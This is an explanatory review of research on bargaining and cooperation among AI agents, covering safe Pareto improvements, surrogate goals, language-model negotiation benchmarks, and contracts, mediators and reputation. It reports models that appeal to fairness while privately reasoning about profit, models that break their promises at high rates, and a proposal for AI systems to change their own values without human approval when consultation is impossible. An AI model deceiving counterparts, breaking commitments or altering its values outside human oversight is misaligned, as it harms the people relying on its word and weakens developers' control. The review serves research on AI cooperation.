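Stastny and colleagues tested normative disagreement in 2021, using small neural networks that learned from scratch. In one game, two players moved around a grid where coins appeared in pairs. The players had to step on one coin together to collect it, which gave the highest total reward but favoured one of them. Only one player could take the other coin. Some agents followed a rule of maximising the total. Others followed a rule that also counted inequality as a loss, so the less favoured player was supposed to take a coin of its own now and then. A third kind could follow either rule. Scores ranged from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible outcome under one of the two rules.

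| | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same rule did well. When their rules differed, the result depended on which agent held which rule. The score of 0.12 probably comes from the pairing in which each agent held the rule that favoured it. The score of 0.92 probably comes from the pairing in which each held the rule that favoured the other, much as demands of 10 and 6.7 hours would both succeed on the cluster.

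The flexible agents first checked whether a partner was following another acceptable rule, and punished it only if it wasn't. In the simpler of these games, an agent that knew only one rule could not react to a disagreement over which rule to follow, and in the coin game it sometimes mistook it for cheating. But an agent that accepts either rule ends up following the one that a stubborn partner insists on, so a developer that knows its rivals' agents are flexible has a reason to build a stubborn one.

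Recent language models reach agreement far more easily than those networks. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain over the quantity and price of a supply contract, with a buyer who knew more about demand than the seller. Of their 9,840 negotiations, 1,440 were between leading models from different providers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max), and all 1,440 ended in a deal. This counts against the simplest version of Torges's worry, that separately trained systems will often fail to agree.

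However, the set-up made agreement easier than his argument assumes. Both models received the payoff formulas and the same prior probabilities, which removes the prior selection problem. They could also revise their offers, and neither had a way to bind itself beforehand. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which covers 15,000 negotiations among five models, gives another reason for caution. The weaker models did better only on high-value items, where a wide range of acceptable prices made up for poor strategy.

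The split depended heavily on which model sold to which. When Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini 3 Pro, the buyer took 79 per cent of the joint gain, but when Gemini sold to Qwen, the buyer took only 61 per cent. All nine models in the study tended towards an even split. Impatient buyers got 40 per cent, against about 13 per cent in theory, while patient buyers got 71 per cent, against 91 per cent in theory. A rough shared preference for equal division may help strangers settle. The talks still took about three rounds, against 1.25 in theory, and this used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain under Liang and Xu's assumptions about how much delay reduces it.

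Liang and Xu also found that models appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit, which is a poor sign for deliberation. The final terms don't seem to follow from any settled principle either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models correctly inferred what the other side valued but didn't reliably use that information, and that the opening offers largely determined the outcome. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also found that leading models nearly always closed a deal but differed in how much they gained from it.

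Using the same model on every side doesn't solve the problem. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one Qwen model represent three groups. One copy could put a single plan to a vote, and all three had to approve it. In one game, a failed vote left the proposer's group with 41 points and the other two with 42 each. Another copy had requested a plan that would have given the proposer's group 51 points and the other two 58 and 60. The proposer instead put forward a plan that gave its own group 77, the requesting copy's group 33, and the third group 71. The requesting copy voted no, so all three groups got less than they would have under the plan it had requested.

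Plans that benefited all three groups passed in only 6 of 60 such games, even though the representative at risk of losing had asked for one every time. When the proposer also saw a simple count of how many groups would gain under each plan, the figure rose to 31. Choosing a plan at random would have put a mutually beneficial one to the vote about half the time, so 31 is not evidence of skilled bargaining. The proposer failed because it ignored a veto it could have predicted, not because fairness rules clashed. Unlike Liang and Xu's models, it had no chance to make a second offer.

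### Who could fix a common rule

Alder and Brook could most simply name a rule for dividing windfalls in their lease, but agents that deal with strangers have no earlier contract in which to name one. Torges thinks that developers are better placed to choose a rule than later, more capable systems, mainly because developers know less. A developer today can hardly tell whether Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky would favour its systems over thousands of future negotiations, but it can see that a breakdown would be bad for everyone. It is in a similar position to the agents choosing a rule for a hundred windfalls. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding disaster than about small extra gains, which makes them easier to satisfy.

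Developers can't write a bargaining solution directly into a neural network, because its rules and beliefs may exist only implicitly in what it has learned. Torges suggests that developers agree on things they do control, such as training rewards, training environments, or the instructions for people who rate an agent's behaviour in negotiations. They could also train or test their systems against one another. A third party could sell a bargaining module good enough that every developer installs it, giving them a common rule without any agreement between them. Developers could also build one joint system, so that no bargaining between systems remains. Torges prefers this in principle but expects most developers to find compatible separate systems cheaper.

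His case has several weak points, some of which he raises himself. Developers face their own Bach or Stravinsky game when choosing a rule. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its rule, but in a close race each may lock in a rule before seeing what the rest have done. Requiring new systems to pass tests against existing ones would encourage later developers to adapt, but it would also reward whoever released first. Even identical training can produce different rules because networks start from random weights. Competition law might also restrict what rivals may agree about how their agents bargain.

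The argument also assumes that developers don't know how their models compare, which is becoming less true. Liang and Xu have published results showing which provider's models take the larger share as buyers and as sellers. A developer that knows its model does well under today's loose habits has less reason to accept a common rule. And since developers replace their models every few months, an agreement about training would have to hold for each new generation.

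Developers could leave the choice of a rule for selecting an agreement to later AI systems, which may understand bargaining much better than anyone does now. Those systems can use that understanding only if nobody has already committed them to a demand, so developers could restrict early commitments in the meantime. In case the parties' rules conflict, developers could also prepare a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off.

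## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

A common bargaining rule makes a breakdown less likely, but two agents may still make incompatible demands. The companies can prepare for this by making the breakdown itself cheaper. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study players who each hand a game to a representative, such as an AI agent. Each player trusts its representative to play well but can't predict its choices. The players may jointly change the instructions, for example by removing options or by telling the representatives to value outcomes differently. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every player,

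u(Π(new game)) ≥ u(Π(original game)) with certainty.

Here Π(game) is the outcome the representatives would reach in a game, and u is what that outcome is really worth to the player.

A change isn't safe if it helps only on average, or only if someone's forecast is right. The coin toss in the scheduling game therefore isn't safe. If the agents would have settled on X without it, Alder would have got 3, half a point more than the 2.5 it averages with the coin. If each company expects its own agent to prevail, both will turn the coin down.

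The certainty depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can claim it or yield, with or without an army. Bringing an army is always better for a country, whatever its neighbour does, so by default both bring one. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of claims as if it were still a war:

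| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first claims | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they claim or yield as they would have. But if both claim, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Each country's instruction must apply only if its neighbour gives the matching one, because a country with an army would gain 5 against an unarmed neighbour, and the neighbour would lose 5.

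People who set rules for others can use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses it to compare mechanisms, such as two auction designs, without predicting which equilibrium participants will reach.

### A lottery in place of a war

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning. Suppose the land is worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 30.

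| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 | 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 |
| Lottery | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |

Each side has the same chance of getting the land as before and saves the 30 it would have spent on fighting. But they have to agree on the odds. If B believed its chance of winning was above 70 per cent, it would expect more than 40 from war and refuse the lottery.

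However, making failure less damaging can also make a party more likely to refuse an offer. Suppose that without the lottery, A would have asked for 70 and B would have accepted the remaining 30, because war would have given it only 10. With the lottery, B can expect 40 by refusing, so it refuses. The lottery therefore leaves A worse off, with an expected 60 instead of 70.

A is similarly tempted to ask for 85 instead of a guaranteed 70. Suppose B still responds as it did before. If refusal means war, A does better on average by asking for 85 only if the probability that B accepts is above 73 per cent, but this threshold falls to 40 per cent if refusal means a lottery.

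The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, summarises the remedy as making conflict less damaging while committing to bargain as if it were as damaging as before. B must still accept 30, as it would if refusal meant war, so that the lottery replaces only wars that would have happened anyway.

B would gain by breaking a bare promise to do this, so A needs stronger assurance. If the parties can act through programs that read each other, as in a program equilibrium, each can submit a "renegotiation program" like this one, simplified from DiGiovanni and colleagues:

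```python
def renegotiator(other_program):
    if not renegotiates(other_program):
        return my_default(other_program)
    outcome = play(my_default, other_program.default)
    if my_offer(outcome) == other_program.offer(outcome):
        return my_part(my_offer(outcome))
    return my_part(outcome)
```

The default is the program a party would have used if renegotiation didn't exist. Suppose A's default demands 70 and B's demands 50. These demands would lead to war, so both programs offer the lottery instead, and the parties expect to get 60 and 40. If B's default demands only 30, the deal at 70 and 30 stands. If B submits a program that doesn't renegotiate, A's default runs and war remains possible.

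A's demand is therefore the same whether or not B takes part, a property the Center calls participation independence. But A could still write a tougher default because it expects B to renegotiate. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, also rules this out. Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to meet it before others will deal with them.

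### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether each agent would choose to renegotiate out of self-interest. Each agent picks the program that looks best given its beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong, since the agents aren't assumed to be in equilibrium. If an agent is sure that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate, adding renegotiation to its default can't lower its expected payoff. Either the offers fail to match and the default result stands, or they match and both sides do at least as well.

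But the offers may well not match, because many outcomes could replace a war. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list the replacements it would accept, and this list can depend on the other's program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both. If they don't, the default result stands.

The main theorem in Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives each agent at least the payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least, which the paper calls the player's "least preferred trade outcome". An outcome is efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other.

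In the scheduling game, suppose Alder's program always chooses X and Brook's always chooses Y. The efficient outcomes are X, Y and random mixtures of the two, and each company gets at least 2 in all of them. Alder's agent can add to its list every outcome that gives Brook exactly 2 and Alder 2 or more. Brook's agent can add every outcome that gives Alder exactly 2 and Brook 2 or more. If the lists contain nothing else, they overlap only at (2,2).

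Alder's agent can make this offer without rewarding Brook's agent for holding out to reach the fallback, because Brook would also have got 2 by conceding to X. An offer of 2.5 would reward holding out, so Alder's agent may stop at 2. The agents could produce (2,2) by following a shared coin flip on four nights out of five and letting the jobs collide on the fifth. This is wasteful, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some beliefs consistent with their assumptions give agents no reason to accept anything better.

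Applying the theorem to other disputes shows how much the minimum can vary:

| Dispute | Payoffs if bargaining fails | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules X and Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| The 20 spare hours, for Alder and Brook | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Territory, if war costs each side 30 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Territory, if war costs each side 80 | −20, −40 | 0, 0 |

Brook can use only 10 of the 20 spare hours, so every efficient division leaves Alder at least 10. One such division gives Brook none, so the theorem guarantees Brook nothing. In the territory example, a side that surrenders all the land gets 0. When war costs 30, both sides expect more than 0 from fighting, so the guarantee doesn't help them. The lottery would still be better for both, but the theorem doesn't show they will adopt it. When war costs 80, the guarantee does rule out war, though it may leave the parties far short of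 the lottery's 60 and 40. It protects against conflicts that both sides consider worse than total surrender, as a nuclear exchange might be.

### Which assumptions hold for real systems

The theorem requires a good deal of both the agents and their surroundings.

| Assumption | On the cluster |
|---|---|
| Each agent knows what every outcome is worth to the other | Doubtful, since Brook can misstate what an hour is worth |
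| Both agents take part through programs that bind them | Possible if the scheduler accepts requests only from those programs |
| Each can check what the other's program does and would have done against other programs | Possible for short programs, but not for today's neural networks |
| Both commit at the same time, and neither treats its own choice as evidence of the other's | A sealed deadline handles the timing, but two copies of one model may well choose alike |
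| Every program finishes running | A time limit with a fixed fallback can ensure this |
| Intermediate outcomes are available | A shared coin supplies them |
| Both use the same rule to pick from the overlap, and adding outcomes that are better for both never makes its pick worse for either | The companies can write this into their lease |
| Each maximises its expected payoff and, between equally good programs, prefers the one that allows more agreements | Developers would have to train or instruct agents to do this |
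| Neither expects punishment for renegotiating or for adding the fallback to its list | Disputed |

Some of these assumptions are easier to relax than others. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect to extend their method to private information, and the Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument still holds when agents commit at different times. Agreeing on the picking rule is also easier than agreeing on a division. If the rule favours Brook, Alder's agent can shorten its list to compensate, so neither side has much reason to fight over it.

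The assumption about punishment is less well supported. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that Brook's agent has no reason to retaliate when Alder's adds a fallback that is no better for Brook than conceding. But the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the published program offers the fallback however hard the other side bargains, so Brook's agent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this, but hasn't confirmed that the proof would still work. An agent that never renegotiates might also make tougher demands of any counterpart that does, without looking at the details of its program. Until someone repairs the argument, the theorem only shows what agents with particular beliefs would do, and rational agents may not hold those beliefs.

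AI systems may not always need to read each other's programs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. For example, Brook can check the log to see which schedule Alder followed, even though it can't check how heavily Alder's neural network weighs a collision.

### Diverting a threat

An agent can also protect its principal on its own by giving whoever threatens it a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

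Suppose Brook's agent threatens to freeze the cluster, which would make Alder lose 10 points and Brook lose 4. Alder could build its agent to treat the deletion of a worthless archive of old files as a 10-point loss too. If Brook would lose fewer points by deleting the archive than by freezing the cluster, its agent will prefer to threaten the archive. Alder's agent gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, Alder loses only the archive.

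The same problem arises here, because a side gains bargaining power when carrying out its threat would do it less harm. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows this with the Nash solution. If Alder pays *R* to prevent a freeze, the product of the two sides' gains over a carried-out threat is (10 − *R*)(4 + *R*), which is largest at *R* = 3. If Brook can delete the archive without any loss to itself, the product becomes (10 − *R*)*R* and the payment rises to 5. Alder can prevent most of this increase by choosing a surrogate that Brook would lose almost as much by attacking. If Brook would lose 3.9 by deleting the archive, the payment is only 3.05.

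To set this up, Alder would need to know Brook's costs. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most settings the two sides don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. If the surrogate is too expensive to attack, Brook's agent will go back to threatening the cluster.

### Keeping failure costly by selling the savings

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way around the catch that uses an outside buyer. Applied to the scheduling game, it would work like this:

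1. Alder and Brook sell a contract that pays the buyer 5 points if their agents disagree. They divide the price equally.
2. Each agent writes X or Y on a token, and both reveal their tokens together.
3. If the tokens match, the companies follow that schedule and keep the proceeds.
4. If the tokens differ, the companies run schedule X anyway, which is worth 5 points in total, and hand all 5 to the buyer.

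Disagreement still leaves each company with nothing from the night's work, so neither agent has a reason to bargain harder. If the buyer expects the agents to randomise as in the game's third equilibrium, it will expect the tokens to differ 52 per cent of the time and value the contract at 2.6 points. Each company gets half of that, which raises its average from 1.2 to 2.5 points, the same as it would get from the coin toss.

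This requires payoffs that the companies can exchange for money, and a buyer who can't influence the agents. The second condition must be enforced, because the buyer profits from every disagreement. The companies must also make no other commitments before the sale and keep the price hidden until the agents have played, so that it doesn't reveal what the buyer expects.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player to see how often safe improvements exist. They compared several methods, but not the outside buyer. In a token game, the players commit to real actions for each combination of tokens.

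| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token games with payments between players | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make safe improvements possible in far more games, but in most of those additional games only one player can gain. Payments also give the players more to argue about. The percentages come from games with random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often Alder and Brook would find an improvement.

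### Reasons the parties might not use one

When several safe improvements exist, the parties may disagree about which to use. In the territory dispute, A might insist on the lottery at 60 to 40 while B insists on a fair coin. If neither gives way, they fight. Less is at stake in this second dispute than in the first, because the choice of lottery shifts only 10 points, while either lottery beats war by at least 20 for A and 30 for B. It can help if each agent lists the outcomes it would accept, but an agent that lists both lotteries gives the other a reason to list only its favourite.

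A party may also refuse the lottery so that its threats remain damaging. If B will bargain as before, A gains nothing by refusing. But suppose A can't verify this, and the default is a 95 per cent chance of a deal at 70 and a 5 per cent chance of war. Replacing the war with a lottery saves A 1.5 points on average. If B breaks its commitment to bargain as before and rejects the deal, A loses 10 points whenever the two would otherwise have reached a deal. A should therefore refuse the lottery if it thinks the chance of B cheating is above about 16 per cent. Parties that rarely fight have the least reason to take this risk.

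Another problem is that a safe improvement beats the default but may not beat every other strategy. If Alder can commit first, it might prefer to collect 3 by publishing a program that always chooses X. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may have committed itself to resisting such tactics, or may want a reputation for doing so, but has no reason to resist a change that doesn't hurt it. Their answer works only if Alder expects the other side to resist such tactics.

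Earlier decisions can also rule out adopting a surrogate goal. In the Center's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war then leaves no humans to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consultation is impossible. Developers would have good reason to hesitate, since they would be relying on the system to judge whether the exception applied and whether its new goal was harmless. An agent that settles its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal may also set them too high, knowing that threats will soon have a harmless target.

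The Center's research agenda, published in April 2026, includes tests of whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, miss a safe improvement when one is clearly advisable, or misjudge how settled the theory is. The Center plans to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulations. It also wants to see whether giving models reading material on the subject improves their behaviour.

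Results so far are preliminary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements, and an unfinished benchmark, but gives no scores. Based on anecdotal evidence, the agenda describes current models as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject. The Center says its very limited capacity is holding the work back, and in August it ran a four-week course to train more people to do this work.

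## Contracts, mediators and reputation

A safe Pareto improvement limits the damage when agents fail to agree, but it doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to restrain itself and then padding its request anyway. Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts all address the temptation to break such an agreement, and none of them requires Alder to read the program that Brook's agent runs.

### Four ways to change the padding game

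In a single night of the padding game, padding earns an agent one point more than restraint, whatever the other agent does. But Alder and Brook share the cluster every night, so each agent can answer tonight's padding tomorrow. Suppose both agents restrain themselves until one of them pads, after which both pad forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If δ is the probability that another night follows this one, an agent that always restrains itself expects

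2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

An agent that pads tonight gets 3 points now and 1 on every later night, for an expected total of 3 + δ / (1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another night. Restraint earns 2 points a night, or 2 / (1 − δ) in total, which is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. With an 80 per cent chance of another night, restraint is worth 10 points and padding 7.

This works only if the agents don't know which night is the last. If the lease ends on Friday, neither agent has anything to lose by padding that night. Restraint on Thursday therefore earns no reward, so they pad on Thursday too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night. Some language models apply this reasoning only to the last round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent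 of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. A lease that renews automatically would help Alder and Brook, but both agents would know the last night again once either company gave notice.

Reputation extends the threat of punishment to agents that never meet twice, because an agent's next partner can punish it. This requires lasting identities and partners who can see an agent's record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which a donor gives up *c* so that a stranger gains a larger amount *b*, and show that cooperation can last if the weight agents put on the next round is at least *c*/*b*. In the padding game, an agent that shows restraint loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, so the threshold is again one half.

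The record also has to show why an agent padded. Suppose Brook's agent pads against a known cheat, as the strategy requires. A stranger who sees only the padding will take Brook's agent for a cheat and pad against it. Under a rule called standing, an agent loses its good standing only by padding against a partner in good standing. To apply this rule, strangers also need the records of the agent's earlier partners, and they need to agree on them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, which found that leading rules of this kind can become unstable when agents hold different, noisy information.

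A mediator is a third party to whom players may hand their decision and whose rule for acting they know in advance. Suppose a neutral firm offers to submit requests for both companies. If both agents delegate to it, it submits two restrained requests. If only one delegates, it pads that agent's request. Alder's payoffs are then:

| | Brook's agent delegates | Brook's agent restrains itself | Brook's agent pads |
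|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Alder's agent restrains itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Alder's agent pads** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than padding, and it earns more if Brook's agent delegates too. Nobody has to keep records or collect a payment, but both companies must trust the mediator to follow its rule.

With a contract, the companies can instead agree that an agent that pads pays 2 points to a partner that restrained itself:

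| | Brook's agent restrains itself | Brook's agent pads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent restrains itself** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Alder's agent pads** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Restraint now earns 2 points and padding earns 1, whatever the other agent does. As with a fine, any amount above 1 point is enough to make restraint the better choice, but this payment goes to the company that lost out.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that all four devices can support an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, though repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Mutual padding also remains an equilibrium, including under the contract device, because agents that expect padding can reject the contract. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives a stronger result for contracts in games where the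 players observe everything. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium in which players also act rationally after any earlier move achieves the best total outcome. *CoopEval* adds that such contracts can divide that total very unequally.

### Which devices work among language models

Since theory allows both good and bad outcomes, Tewolde and colleagues tested what language models do. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All of these now have successors. Every model played with every other, which makes the test unusually relevant to systems that mix different models. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points.

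The models played four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the padding game. In the public goods game, three players chose whether to pay into a pool that grew by half before they shared it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each picked a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gained at the other's expense, so each had an incentive to undercut the other by one. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

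Under repetition and reputation, the models faced an 80 per cent chance of another round and saw the last three rounds. In theory, even this short memory deters padding, because a model that pads gains 1 point and then loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over the next three rounds. For the mediator and the contract, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and they played under the winning design. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

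The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the models achieved, calculated from their payoffs. Zero means they did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
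| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, nearly all the models defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time but mostly refused to contribute to the public pool. Affonso measured much higher cooperation rates in some models, but in games of five to twenty rounds, where cooperating can raise a player's total payoff.

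Contracts did best on average, though repetition beat them in the trust game. Their largest lead was in the public goods game, where repetition achieved only a third of the possible gain. One likely reason is that a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts the third player, while a contract can charge the free rider alone.

Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Voting helped both mechanisms because a group needs only one good proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the trust game, every model except Claude produced a workable contract only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

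Contracts divided the gains unevenly, which the average does not show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56. Claude's payoff in the public goods game averaged 0.85, below the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They ran each combination only three times, and this result varied a great deal. Even so, Alder should check how a proposed contract divides the gains as well as whether it stops padding.

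#### Selection among models

The last column comes from a simulation of users who switch to whichever model earns more. The simulation starts with equal numbers of each model, and at each of 1,000 steps a model's share grows or shrinks according to its payoff against the current mix. Selection removed the few cooperators when there was no device. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, it removed the models that played badly, and the remaining population cooperated almost completely. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because the results under reputation don't break down into separate pairings.

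This is encouraging for companies that worry about competitive pressure. But the simulation only reweights six fixed models. It doesn't include developers who train new models to find loopholes in the contracts, which they would be under pressure to do if a loophole were profitable.

#### Why reputation did badly

Reputation gave the weakest results, and richer records, which the standing rule needs, made them worse. The models didn't seem to reward a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Cooperation was also higher when future rounds were less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent.

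Zhu and colleagues got much better results from gossip. After each encounter in their donation game, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated. With it, cooperation ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, and was generally higher when agents put more weight on the future. Most models also outscored a pair of planted colluders who always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism.

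The two experiments use different games and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of gossip. But Zhu and colleagues did test a simpler signal by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents that 1 was the good signal. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. A reputation system for different kinds of agents therefore needs a shared standard for what its ratings mean, and scores alone may not give strangers the reasons they need.

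### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

The players in CoopEval's games could describe every relevant action in a few words. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced CT-Bench, a board game in which agents have to work out what to promise. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green chips, and gives up a chip of the square's colour whenever it moves onto a square. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise.

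Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves and then break those promises. Once Red has crossed the blue squares on its route with Blue's help, it gains nothing by keeping its promise to pay for Blue's next red square. Without contracts, six models instructed to be selfish broke 32 per cent of such promises on average. The rates ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. The other four models were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and two Llama 4 models.

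Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 independent boards, both players could finish alone. On 20 mutually dependent boards, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, which they call asymmetric, Red could finish alone but Blue needed its help. Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three forms of contract:

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A language model acting as judge turns the agreement into a structured file, both players confirm it, and the game then transfers the chips automatically.
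- **Squares, in ordinary language.** The players make the same kind of agreement but keep only their conversation. The judge rereads it at each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- **Points, in code.** The players agree how many points each will hand over if it finishes. The game deducts them at the end.

| Contract | Both players finish | Share of the best joint score | Both beat going alone (asymmetric boards) |
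|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% | 6% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 57% | 75% | 9% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 78% | 10% |

The first two columns of figures cover all 80 boards. Contracts mattered little on independent boards, where neither player needed help. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract that specified squares in code, and 46 per cent with one that specified them in ordinary language. On asymmetric boards, the contract in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but had no significant effect on the stronger player's. Red would therefore have lost little by refusing it. Contracts of any form rarely left both players better off than if they had gone alone.

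With a points contract, players don't have to list squares. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) similarly favours payments over contracts that dictate actions, because specifying an action for every situation is burdensome. In CT-Bench, however, points contracts barely improved on having no contract. They gave a player some reason to help its partner finish, but the partner still depended on promises that the player could break.

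#### When the partners differ

The main experiment paired each model with a copy of itself, so it says little about agents from different developers. In a smaller test, 320 games on the mutually dependent boards, Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models. These were GPT-4.1's average scores, taking both orders of play together:

| GPT-4.1's partner | No contract | Squares, in code |
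|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2 | 51 |

Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1. Qwen kept 6 per cent of its promises when it moved first and none when it moved second. The contract helped GPT-4.1 when it played with Qwen but lowered its score when it played with Haiku. If the same holds on the cluster, Alder has most to gain from a contract with a stranger, and may do better with informal promises once Brook's agent has proved dependable. The test covers only two pairs of older models, with one game per board in each condition.

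### What a contract leaves open

A contract is incomplete if it omits a situation that matters, or if it depends on facts no outsider can verify. Suppose Alder and Brook sign the contract that charges 2 points for padding. One night the cluster's supplier warns of possible failures, and Brook's agent requests 20 spare machines as a precaution. The contract doesn't mention precautions. Alder calls the request padding, while Brook argues that its job "needed" a reserve. Even on an ordinary night, the hours a job needs may depend on whether Brook wants the result by three or by six.

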